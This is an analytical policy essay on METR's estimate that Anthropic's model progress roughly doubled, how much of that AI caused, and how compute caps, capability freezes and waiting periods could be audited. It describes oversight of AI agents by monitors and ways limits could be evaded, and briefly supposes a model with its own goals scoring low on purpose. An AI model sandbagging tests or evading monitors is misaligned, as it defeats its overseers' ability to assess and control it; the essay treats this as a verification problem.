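METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. It saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR takes no payment for such work but accepts free use of the companies' models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

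METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that this was a single jump with Claude Mythos and not a lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reach that conclusion.

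The size of the speed-up is less certain than the interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also covers mostly well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work could differ.

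METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for crediting AI. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Full publication might not have resolved the question, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

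### How Tadepalli divides the credit

A laboratory can run many more experiments without growing its training runs any faster, so ruling out training compute doesn't rule out research compute. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, quotes an Anthropic researcher who said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code."

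The calculation uses Greenblatt's formula, in which the speed of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Here, labour and compute are each relative to where their old trends would have put them.

1. AI makes researchers m times as productive.
2. Each chip becomes more useful, because researchers have more good ideas to test on it. If extra compute always costs the same, the company does best by increasing research compute m times as well.
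3. Research then goes m^0.55 × m^0.45 = m times as fast.
4. On a log scale, 55% of this gain comes from labour and 45% from compute.
5. METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration. Splitting this 55 to 45 gives 44% for AI and 36% for research compute, and leaves the other 20% unexplained.

Applied to METR's estimate of 1.9, the 80% corresponds to a factor of 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67. Researchers would be 67% more productive, which alone speeds up progress 1.33 times, and they would have 67% more compute than the old trend implied, which adds a factor of 1.26. Everything else contributes a factor of 1.14. (The three multiply to 1.9.)

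### Does extra compute always cost the same?

The assumption in step 2 is probably false, as Tadepalli acknowledges. Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers. It would presumably take them from the least valuable uses first, so each further chip would cost it more. The more steeply the cost rises, the less compute the company adds, and the more of the credit goes to AI. Working through the formula with different costs gives:

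| When research compute doubles, the cost of adding more | Extra compute if researchers become twice as productive | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's share of all the acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 100% | 55% | 44% |
| Rises by 15% | 66% | 63% | 50% |
| Doubles | 28% | 77% | 62% |
| Rises 2.5 times | 23% | 81% | 64% |

Tadepalli argues in defence that AI gets 80% of the joint effect only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling, which would be very steep. But the claim that AI's share of the whole acceleration is below half needs much stronger support, because a rise of just 15% would overturn it.

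The same is true if Anthropic has been slow to move its compute. AI would account for 80% of the joint effect only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Barlark reports that Tadepalli would be "shocked" if frontier laboratories didn't watch their compute allocation this closely. However, an adjustment only about a quarter short of the ideal would bring AI's share to half.

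AI's share of the total also depends on the exponents. If extra compute costs the same throughout, AI's share is between 24% and 56% across the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Greenblatt considers plausible for labour's exponent. Tadepalli thinks that exponent is more likely to be below 0.55 than above it, because AI companies spend less on research staff than on research compute. If labour and compute are complements, as the researcher's remark about bottlenecks suggests, AI's share of the joint effect stays under 75% even when the cost quadruples with each doubling.

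Research compute quite likely contributed a substantial part of the speed-up, but AI's share is about as likely to be above half as below it.

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. With so many new chips arriving, Anthropic could have expanded its research compute quickly without taking much from customers. But these figures include compute for customers, and Tadepalli's argument requires research compute to have grown faster than before, since growth at the old rate would have supported only the old pace of progress.

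If research compute used to grow fourfold a year, then in Tadepalli's simplest case it would have grown about 6.7-fold over the past year. Anthropic could have reached that rate without buying chips any faster, for instance by raising research's share of its compute from 40% to 67%. In September, Anthropic named compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development, and published a snapshot of its own allocation. A series of these figures going back to early 2025 would test Tadepalli's argument much better than any further modelling.

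### What each counterfactual implies for a limit

METR and Tadepalli may both be right, because how much of the speed-up was due to AI depends on what we suppose would have happened without it. We could suppose that Anthropic would have lacked both AI's help and the research compute it added because of that help, or that it would have lacked only AI's help. Tadepalli charitably reads METR as making the first assumption, since the extra compute became worth having only once AI could use it. METR's redactions make this hard to confirm.

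With Tadepalli's figures, progress relative to the old pace would be:

| Scenario | Speed |
|---|---|
| What METR estimates happened | 1.9 |
| AI's help kept, research compute held to its old trend | 1.5 |
| AI's help removed, extra research compute kept | 1.4 |
| AI's help and the extra research compute both removed | 1.1 |

On a log scale, METR's 80% is the difference between 1.9 and 1.1, and Tadepalli's 44% is the difference between 1.9 and 1.4. Different limits produce different scenarios, so no single number could describe the effect of every limit.

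A research-ability limit, such as a lag, removes some of AI's help. Whether it also removes the extra research compute depends on why Anthropic added it. If Anthropic expanded its experiments only because AI made them more productive, a strict limit could bring the speed down towards 1.1. But revenue from customers may have funded the expansion. Benjamin Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, and that more revenue means more money for compute. Under a lag, Anthropic could still sell its newest models and spend the proceeds on experiments, so 1.4 seems a better guess than 1.1.

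A cap that held research compute to its old trend would leave AI's help in place and the speed at 1.5. Removing AI's help would be slightly more effective, bringing the speed down to 1.4, but a regulator could match that by setting the cap about 11% below the old trend. On Tadepalli's figures, a research-compute cap therefore looks useful but not clearly better than a research-ability limit. If the cost of extra compute doubled with each doubling of research compute, the comparison would favour the research-ability limit more clearly, because removing AI's help would bring the speed down to about 1.3, while holding research compute to its old trend would leave it at about 1.7.

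On this evidence, a cap on single training runs is the least effective option. It might have lowered the underlying rate of progress, but METR's finding implies that keeping training compute on its old trend would have barely reduced the acceleration.

METR also did not expect experiment compute to be a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months. Tadepalli accepts this because Anthropic can expand its research compute. Anthropic couldn't do that under a cap, so the forecast is not evidence that a cap would fail.

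### How much faster researchers would have to work

Another way to test the role of compute is to estimate how much more productive AI has made Anthropic's researchers. If they are only two or three times as productive, they probably needed more compute to double the pace of progress, but if they are ten times as productive, they may not have.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at about ten. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The reasoning goes as follows:

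1. Capability grows through better algorithms and larger training runs. If training compute keeps its old pace, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. They must go 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two thirds of progress, and three times as fast if they supplied half. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 because the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.
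2. Researchers also need experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and compute grows no faster than before, labour must increase by the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the figure has to be higher still, perhaps ten.

If Anthropic increased its research compute as Tadepalli supposes, the squaring in step 2 is unnecessary. Researchers would then need to be only two to three times as productive, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

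The available measurements give mixed evidence. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher giving a personal view, starts from Anthropic's figure that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, their productivity rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa lowers this to around 2.5, mainly because AI probably helps most with the least important code. If AI also uses more code to do the same thing, the figure could be about two.

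Anthropic's staff informally report a much larger gain, about twelvefold with the company's internal models. Cotra notes that this is close to the estimate of ten, but such reports are poor evidence. In an early-2025 trial by METR, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. Those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do now, but their error was large.

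A randomised experiment avoids this problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment covers only one small task. It also compares two AI models rather than AI with no AI, so the gain over unaided work is probably larger.

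Kwa's estimate fits Tadepalli's account better, while the staff reports fit Cotra's. But Kwa's data are from the spring, and researchers had better models by October. Repeating METR's experiment on several research tasks, with a group that used no AI, could narrow the range considerably.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubled pace of progress, plausibly caused by AI, so whether the company has met it also depends on how people assign credit for the speed-up. The policy measures the doubling against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

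In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. A private version that METR read was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

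METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models was low as of July 15, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one.

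Cotra's conclusion is reasonable if the threshold applies to the overall speed-up and AI only has to be the main cause. METR's central estimate is a speed-up by a factor of about two, and METR attributes most of the increase to AI. The case is weaker if AI's own contribution has to reach a factor of two. In April, Anthropic described the test as an "AI-attributable doubling" of its progress. AI's contribution is about 1.67 by METR's figures, even with the extra research compute credited to AI, and about 1.33 by Tadepalli's.

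A threshold that leaves out compute can also miss a dangerous speed-up. Kwa gives an example in which compute grows eightfold in two years while researchers become 3.5 times as productive. AI alone would barely double the speed of research, but AI and the added compute together would make it about five times as fast.

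## Which limit can be checked and enforced

Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could say only tentatively how much of the speed-up came from AI. A regulator enforcing a limit would need facts that are easier to establish, such as how many chips a company has. But counting chips is only enough to enforce a cap on that number. The other compute limits depend on what a company did with its chips, and the evidence for that is mostly in the company's own records.

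| Limit | What an inspector checks | Who holds the records | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total stock of chips | Serial numbers, buildings and power use | Chipmakers, cloud companies and utilities | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before registration began |
| FLOP per training run | Which jobs went into a model, and how hard the chips worked | The developer | Missing training stages and wrong utilisation figures |
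| Research compute | The purpose of every job | The developer | Mislabelled work, and work done elsewhere |
| Freeze at a capability level | Each model's test scores, and where it runs | The developer and outside testers | Tests that understate ability |
| Lag or waiting period | When training ended, and where the new model runs | The developer | Disputed dates and unrecorded use |

### Counting chips

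To use a chip registry, a regulator subtracts the chips that owners have scrapped from the number that left the factory, then compares the result with what inspectors find in registered data centres. TSMC makes the vast majority of advanced AI chips, so most of the factory count comes from one company. The regulator could check that count against sales of the specialised memory these chips need, which also comes from very few suppliers.

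A government can compare the number of chips that should exist with the number it can account for. It can then know that 15,000 chips are missing without knowing where they are, but nobody can count the algorithms that a covert project has.

Even a small share of untraced chips could support a large training run, though. Plan A estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips. For every million H100 equivalents in the world, the other 1.5% would be 15,000, nearly enough to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in six months. If there were ten million and a single project had all the untraced ones, the same run would take less than three weeks.

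Chips can go missing through smuggling. American export controls already depend on knowing where chips end up, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) discusses the failure of those controls as one of the main objections to an American slowdown. Factory registration would help with new chips, because inspectors could use a missing chip's serial number to find its last known owner. It would help less with chips sold before the registry existed, which a government would have to trace through old invoices.

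Power use offers a way to check compute without relying on what the owner reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses power capacity as one source for estimating how much compute the largest developers use. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including the rest of its server and the cooling, 100,000 of them draw 140 megawatts, as much as roughly 115,000 American homes, and a utility could hardly overlook that. A thousand draw 1.4 megawatts, which would not stand out as a factory's power use. The 16 that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as two or three home car chargers.

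Spreading training over many sites defeats only some of these checks. Sixteen sites with a thousand H100s each could together do 10^26 FLOP in six months, if slow connections between them didn't waste too much time. None of the sites would look unusual from outside. A rule that covered only large clusters would miss them all, but a complete chip registry would still include all 16,000 H100s.

Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, use the term "compute structuring" for splitting or modifying workloads to avoid regulation. They think it can probably be detected using information that cloud companies could realistically collect. That information would not help with chips that a developer owns outright or has hidden.

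To enforce a cap on each company's compute, a regulator needs the cloud companies' records because, as Epoch AI points out, some developers rent most of the compute they use. Renting complicates the accounting, but it also gives the regulator a second set of records from a business with less reason than the developer to hide the work.

Inspectors would have to look well beyond the best-known AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A registry limited to those five would probably miss most of the world's AI compute, though this could change within a few years if they keep adding compute faster than everyone else.

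### Why the total for one training run is harder to check

A chip count describes a single moment, while the FLOP total for a training run covers weeks or months. To calculate that total, an inspector multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 30 days. The training run uses 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.3 × 10^25 at 50%. Only the second total exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25, so an inspector who knew the number of chips and the length of the run would still need performance logs to tell whether the developer had crossed it.

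The inspector also has to know which jobs belong to the run. A developer might pretrain a model on one cluster in spring, generate practice data with an older model in summer, and do the reinforcement learning on a different cluster in autumn. Only the developer's records connect these stages. Aguirre's counting method, which goes back to the last significant human change, would require even more of this history.

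Outsiders have a poor record of guessing the totals, as Kaplan's disclosure showed. The companies know the real figures, and Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that they could publish them right away. Publication would end much of the guesswork, but a regulator enforcing a cap would still have to confirm that a company had included every stage.

Even an exact total of training compute is a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI notes that compute improves capability at different rates in different stages of training, and that in current models extra compute probably adds more in reasoning training than in other stages. Two models with the same total could therefore differ greatly in capability if one developer spent a larger share on reasoning training. A per-run cap is harder to verify than a cap on chips, and less informative once verified.

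### Auditing research compute

A cap on research compute requires an auditor to find out what each job was for. Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme, which underpins their plan to move compute out of capabilities research, has four steps:

1. The company logs every job, with the type of chip, the number of chip-hours and the person or account responsible. Research jobs also come with their code and datasets. Jobs that run a model come with the model's name, the amount of text and, where the company keeps it, the transcript.
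2. The company converts its different chips into one unit and sorts the jobs into capabilities research and other work, using both AI and human reviewers. It estimates separately how much compute was idle, for example because of breakdowns or newly delivered chips.
3. It publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.
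4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

The logs would also link each research job to the agent that started it and to any agents or jobs it started. Without these links, an auditor could see a safety project and a large training run but not know that one had launched the other.

Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects labelled as something other than capabilities research, picked at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute under those labels really went to capabilities research, the chance that at least one of the 30 picks would be an example is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If only 2% was mislabelled, one report would have a 45% chance of including an example, but six months of reports would almost certainly include one. The method has two weaknesses. Someone has to recognise capabilities research from a description the company wrote, and the sample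 can't include jobs missing from the log.

Dean and Larsen consider this basic version "not sufficiently robust to verify an AI slowdown", because a slowdown would put much more pressure on companies to cheat. Their biggest worries are research that uses compute outside the company and capabilities research that the company classifies as something else. They note that either can happen without explicit deception, since people adjust their work to suit whatever the auditor measures. Executives could also lie, or employees could hide work from their own leadership.

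Dean and Larsen claim that additional measures could keep the error at about 6% even under significant pressure. A strict cap needs a more accurate audit than a loose one. If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, a company with a 20% cap might use 26% for capabilities research. With Greenblatt's exponents, research would then go about an eighth faster than the regulator intended. But Lifland and colleagues' August proposal left at most 5% for everything other than customers and safety research. An error of the same size would more than double that allowance and make research over 40% faster.

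A 6% error could also hide enough research to make important discoveries. In the hypothetical laboratory with 100,000 H100s, 6% is 6,000 chips, which could do about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. That is roughly 50 times the compute used in the published experiments behind all 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue. The audit could limit the amount of hidden research reasonably well, but not what researchers discover with it.

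A broad definition of capabilities research could reduce the error. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than overlook work that speeds up AI progress. They point out that counting everything an AI company does would be the simplest rule and that companies could not game it. They allow exceptions because companies could then use the rest of their compute for safety, and because giving outsiders access to the models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. If the exceptions for narrow safety work and product development proved too hard to judge, a regulator could drop them.

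Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. This makes sense for an audit that adds up chip-hours, but is harder to defend if the aim is to slow the discovery of algorithms, because some algorithms, including the transformer, took very little compute to develop.

Enforcement also depends on the penalty for a false report. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial disclosures or to a regulation with penalties large enough to deter violations. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully to avoid signing something false.

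### What Anthropic already reports

Anthropic has shown that a company can produce part of such a breakdown. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports the company's figures for July 13 to 20, when about 6% of its compute for AI research and development (R&D) went to safety research. The share was about 12% for R&D work done with AI.

Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because they leave out the compute for its safety classifiers and for work that improves both safety and capabilities, which Dean and Larsen would also not count as safety research. Anthropic also says the share of compute understates the effort, because safety research generally needs less compute than frontier training.

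The 6% figure is close to the starting point in Dean and Larsen's example, where the company uses 4% of its compute for research with little effect on capabilities and 66% for capabilities research, so the first is about 6% of the two combined. Their proposed reallocation would raise that share to about 35%, and a change of that size would be obvious in Anthropic's figure.

However, the figure would also rise if Anthropic relabelled its projects, and it would stay the same if the company doubled both kinds of research. A regulator would need the total as well as the shares to enforce a cap. It would also need more than one week of data, since a large training run can temporarily take up most of a laboratory's research compute. IT之家 notes that Anthropic calls the measurements prototypes, and that comparing laboratories would require common methods and independent verification.

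### Measuring how capable a model is

To enforce a limit on AI research ability, an inspector has to establish how capable a model is, or at least how old it is, and whether anyone is using it for AI research.

A capability test shows only what a model did with particular tools, instructions and time to reason. Better agent software or a little more training may bring out abilities that the test missed. A test of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, would have badly understated what the company could achieve with o1, which had almost the same pretraining loss.

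Companies usually want their models to score well, but under a freeze they would have a reason to want low scores, because a model that scored above the limit could not be used for AI research. A model with goals of its own might also score low on purpose. Test errors would therefore tend to let through models that are over the limit.

Lifland and colleagues suggest measuring capability with a combined index that includes some private benchmarks, and letting third parties test companies' internal models. Private benchmarks make it harder to prepare a model for a particular test, but they can't guarantee that the test measures the model's full capability.

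Even honest measurements can be disputed, as the wide range of estimates for Anthropic's speed-up shows. If models improved by one point a month and a test understated a model's ability by three points, a laboratory could use that model for research three months earlier than the regulator intended.

### Detecting AI research among ordinary programming

Much AI research is ordinary programming. An engineer who asks a model to find a memory leak or speed up a data pipeline might be working on a payroll system or on the next frontier model, and the code alone may not reveal which.

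Anthropic needed a lot of internal information to measure Claude's role in its model development. According to IT之家, the company sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, extracted about 15,000 model development tasks, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the level of automation. An outsider could not repeat this without access to the company's internal messages.

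AI agents also do far more than people can read. In August, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents, and a real-time monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them. A second system, which reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these go to human reviewers. These systems look for dangerous behaviour rather than forbidden research, but an inspector would face the same volume. If an AI classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand permitted decisions, it would raise a million false alarms a month.

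A broader rule that barred a company from using its newest model for any internal work would be easier to check. The auditor would only have to identify which model did each job, not judge the job's purpose. But the company would lose the model's help with payroll software as well as with AI research. If the rule allowed exceptions, such as the one Anthropic makes for safety and security work during its voluntary 14-day wait, the auditor would have to judge purpose again.

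Lifland points out that an auditor would also have to make sure nobody used the public version of a restricted model for AI research and then brought the results into the company. The company might instead use a competitor's public model. elifland and romeo distinguish lags that apply only inside a company from uniform lags, which also cover external use. A uniform lag would close this gap, but someone would then have to identify AI research among all the other work customers do, and in some cases the company keeps no transcripts to check.

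### Checking a date instead of a score

A waiting period doesn't require a capability test. The logs record when a model's last training job ended, and a fingerprint of its weights identifies the exact version. This is a strong practical reason to prefer Lifland and colleagues' nine-month rule to a freeze.

The date can still cause disputes, because a company might declare a model finished, keep improving it during the required wait, and then use the improved version. To prevent this, further training would have to restart the wait. Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models, so someone would still have to measure capability to decide which models must wait. Applying the wait to every new version would be easier to check but would delay minor fixes.

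A waiting period also requires compute accounting. Lifland argues that nearly any limit short of switching off the chips requires auditors to verify that the compute they can see is being used as the company claims and that no other compute is hidden. Otherwise, a company could follow the rule on its declared chips and run the newest model on others. A research-ability limit therefore needs much of the same verification as a research-compute cap, plus a way to identify which model is running.

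A small amount of hidden compute could also do more damage under a lag than under a research-compute cap. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s hides 1,000 of them. Under the cap, it gains 1,000 chips' worth of research. If the limit is a lag, the company could use those chips to run the newest model and help choose experiments, which could make the other 99,000 chips more productive.

### A regulator with access inside companies

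A domestic regulator can demand logs, place auditors in a company, interview employees and punish false reports. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already require companies to slow down with very little setup, although preparation would make the slowdown more effective and less costly. Their emergency measure, which would require companies to use all their compute to serve customers, is relatively simple to enforce because it permits no research, so regulators don't have to decide which research is allowed.

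METR's assessment shows both the value and the limits of inside access. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted information. But some of Anthropic's redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been redacted. A regulator could act on the redacted evidence in confidence, as a tax office does. Competitors and the public would then have to trust the regulator's conclusion without seeing the reasons.

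Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. This kind of access would make both a research-compute cap and a waiting period practical, because auditors could trace a job from the chip to the person who ordered it. IFP's proposal to set thresholds for particular kinds of automated research would also need this access. A domestic regulator has less need for a cap on all chips, which would be easier to check but would also take compute from customers.

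Domestic rules don't bind foreign developers, however. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) argues on game-theoretic grounds that a slowdown by one country alone doesn't work. Lifland and colleagues are more hopeful, because if American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced algorithms to steal.

### A treaty between rivals

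The United States and China could not easily give each other's inspectors the access that a domestic auditor has, because workload logs, training code and transcripts contain secrets that a rival wants. An inspector can count chips and check serial numbers without seeing any of that material, so the case for capping the stock of chips is strongest in a treaty.

Such a cap does not restrict how each side uses the chips it keeps. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools for checking this are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. It is much easier to confirm that a data centre is shut down than that its chips are serving customers and not training a model. Better tools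 would let the data centres turn back on.

The two countries would also need different levels of accuracy, and an inspection system that satisfied the United States might be far too loose for China. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If inspectors missed 5% of each country's chips, the hidden American compute would equal 45% of China's entire stock, while the hidden Chinese compute would equal about half a percent of the American stock.

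The same imbalance makes it hard to agree on a limit. A percentage cut would preserve the nine-to-one ratio, while an equal limit for each country would remove the American lead in compute. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual agreement. Chips are useful for applying pressure because a government can withhold them from a rival but can't take back algorithms the rival already knows. The threat would weaken as China made more of its own chips, and a treaty would then need inspectors in Chinese factories too.

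Limits on research ability suit a treaty less well. To verify a freeze, each government would have to let the other test its best models, including any that its military uses. A waiting period would not require these tests, but the date when training ended is recorded in the other country's logs. The interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work in MIRI's draft might reveal a large programme but would probably miss a few agents running on a model with two months left in its waiting period.

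Plan A's jointly audited research data centres would give rival governments access closer to what they have at home, and publishing the algorithms would leave auditors with fewer secrets to steal. Governments unwilling to publish would have to restrict what auditors could see, and would again be limited to counting chips and checking whether the data centres were running.
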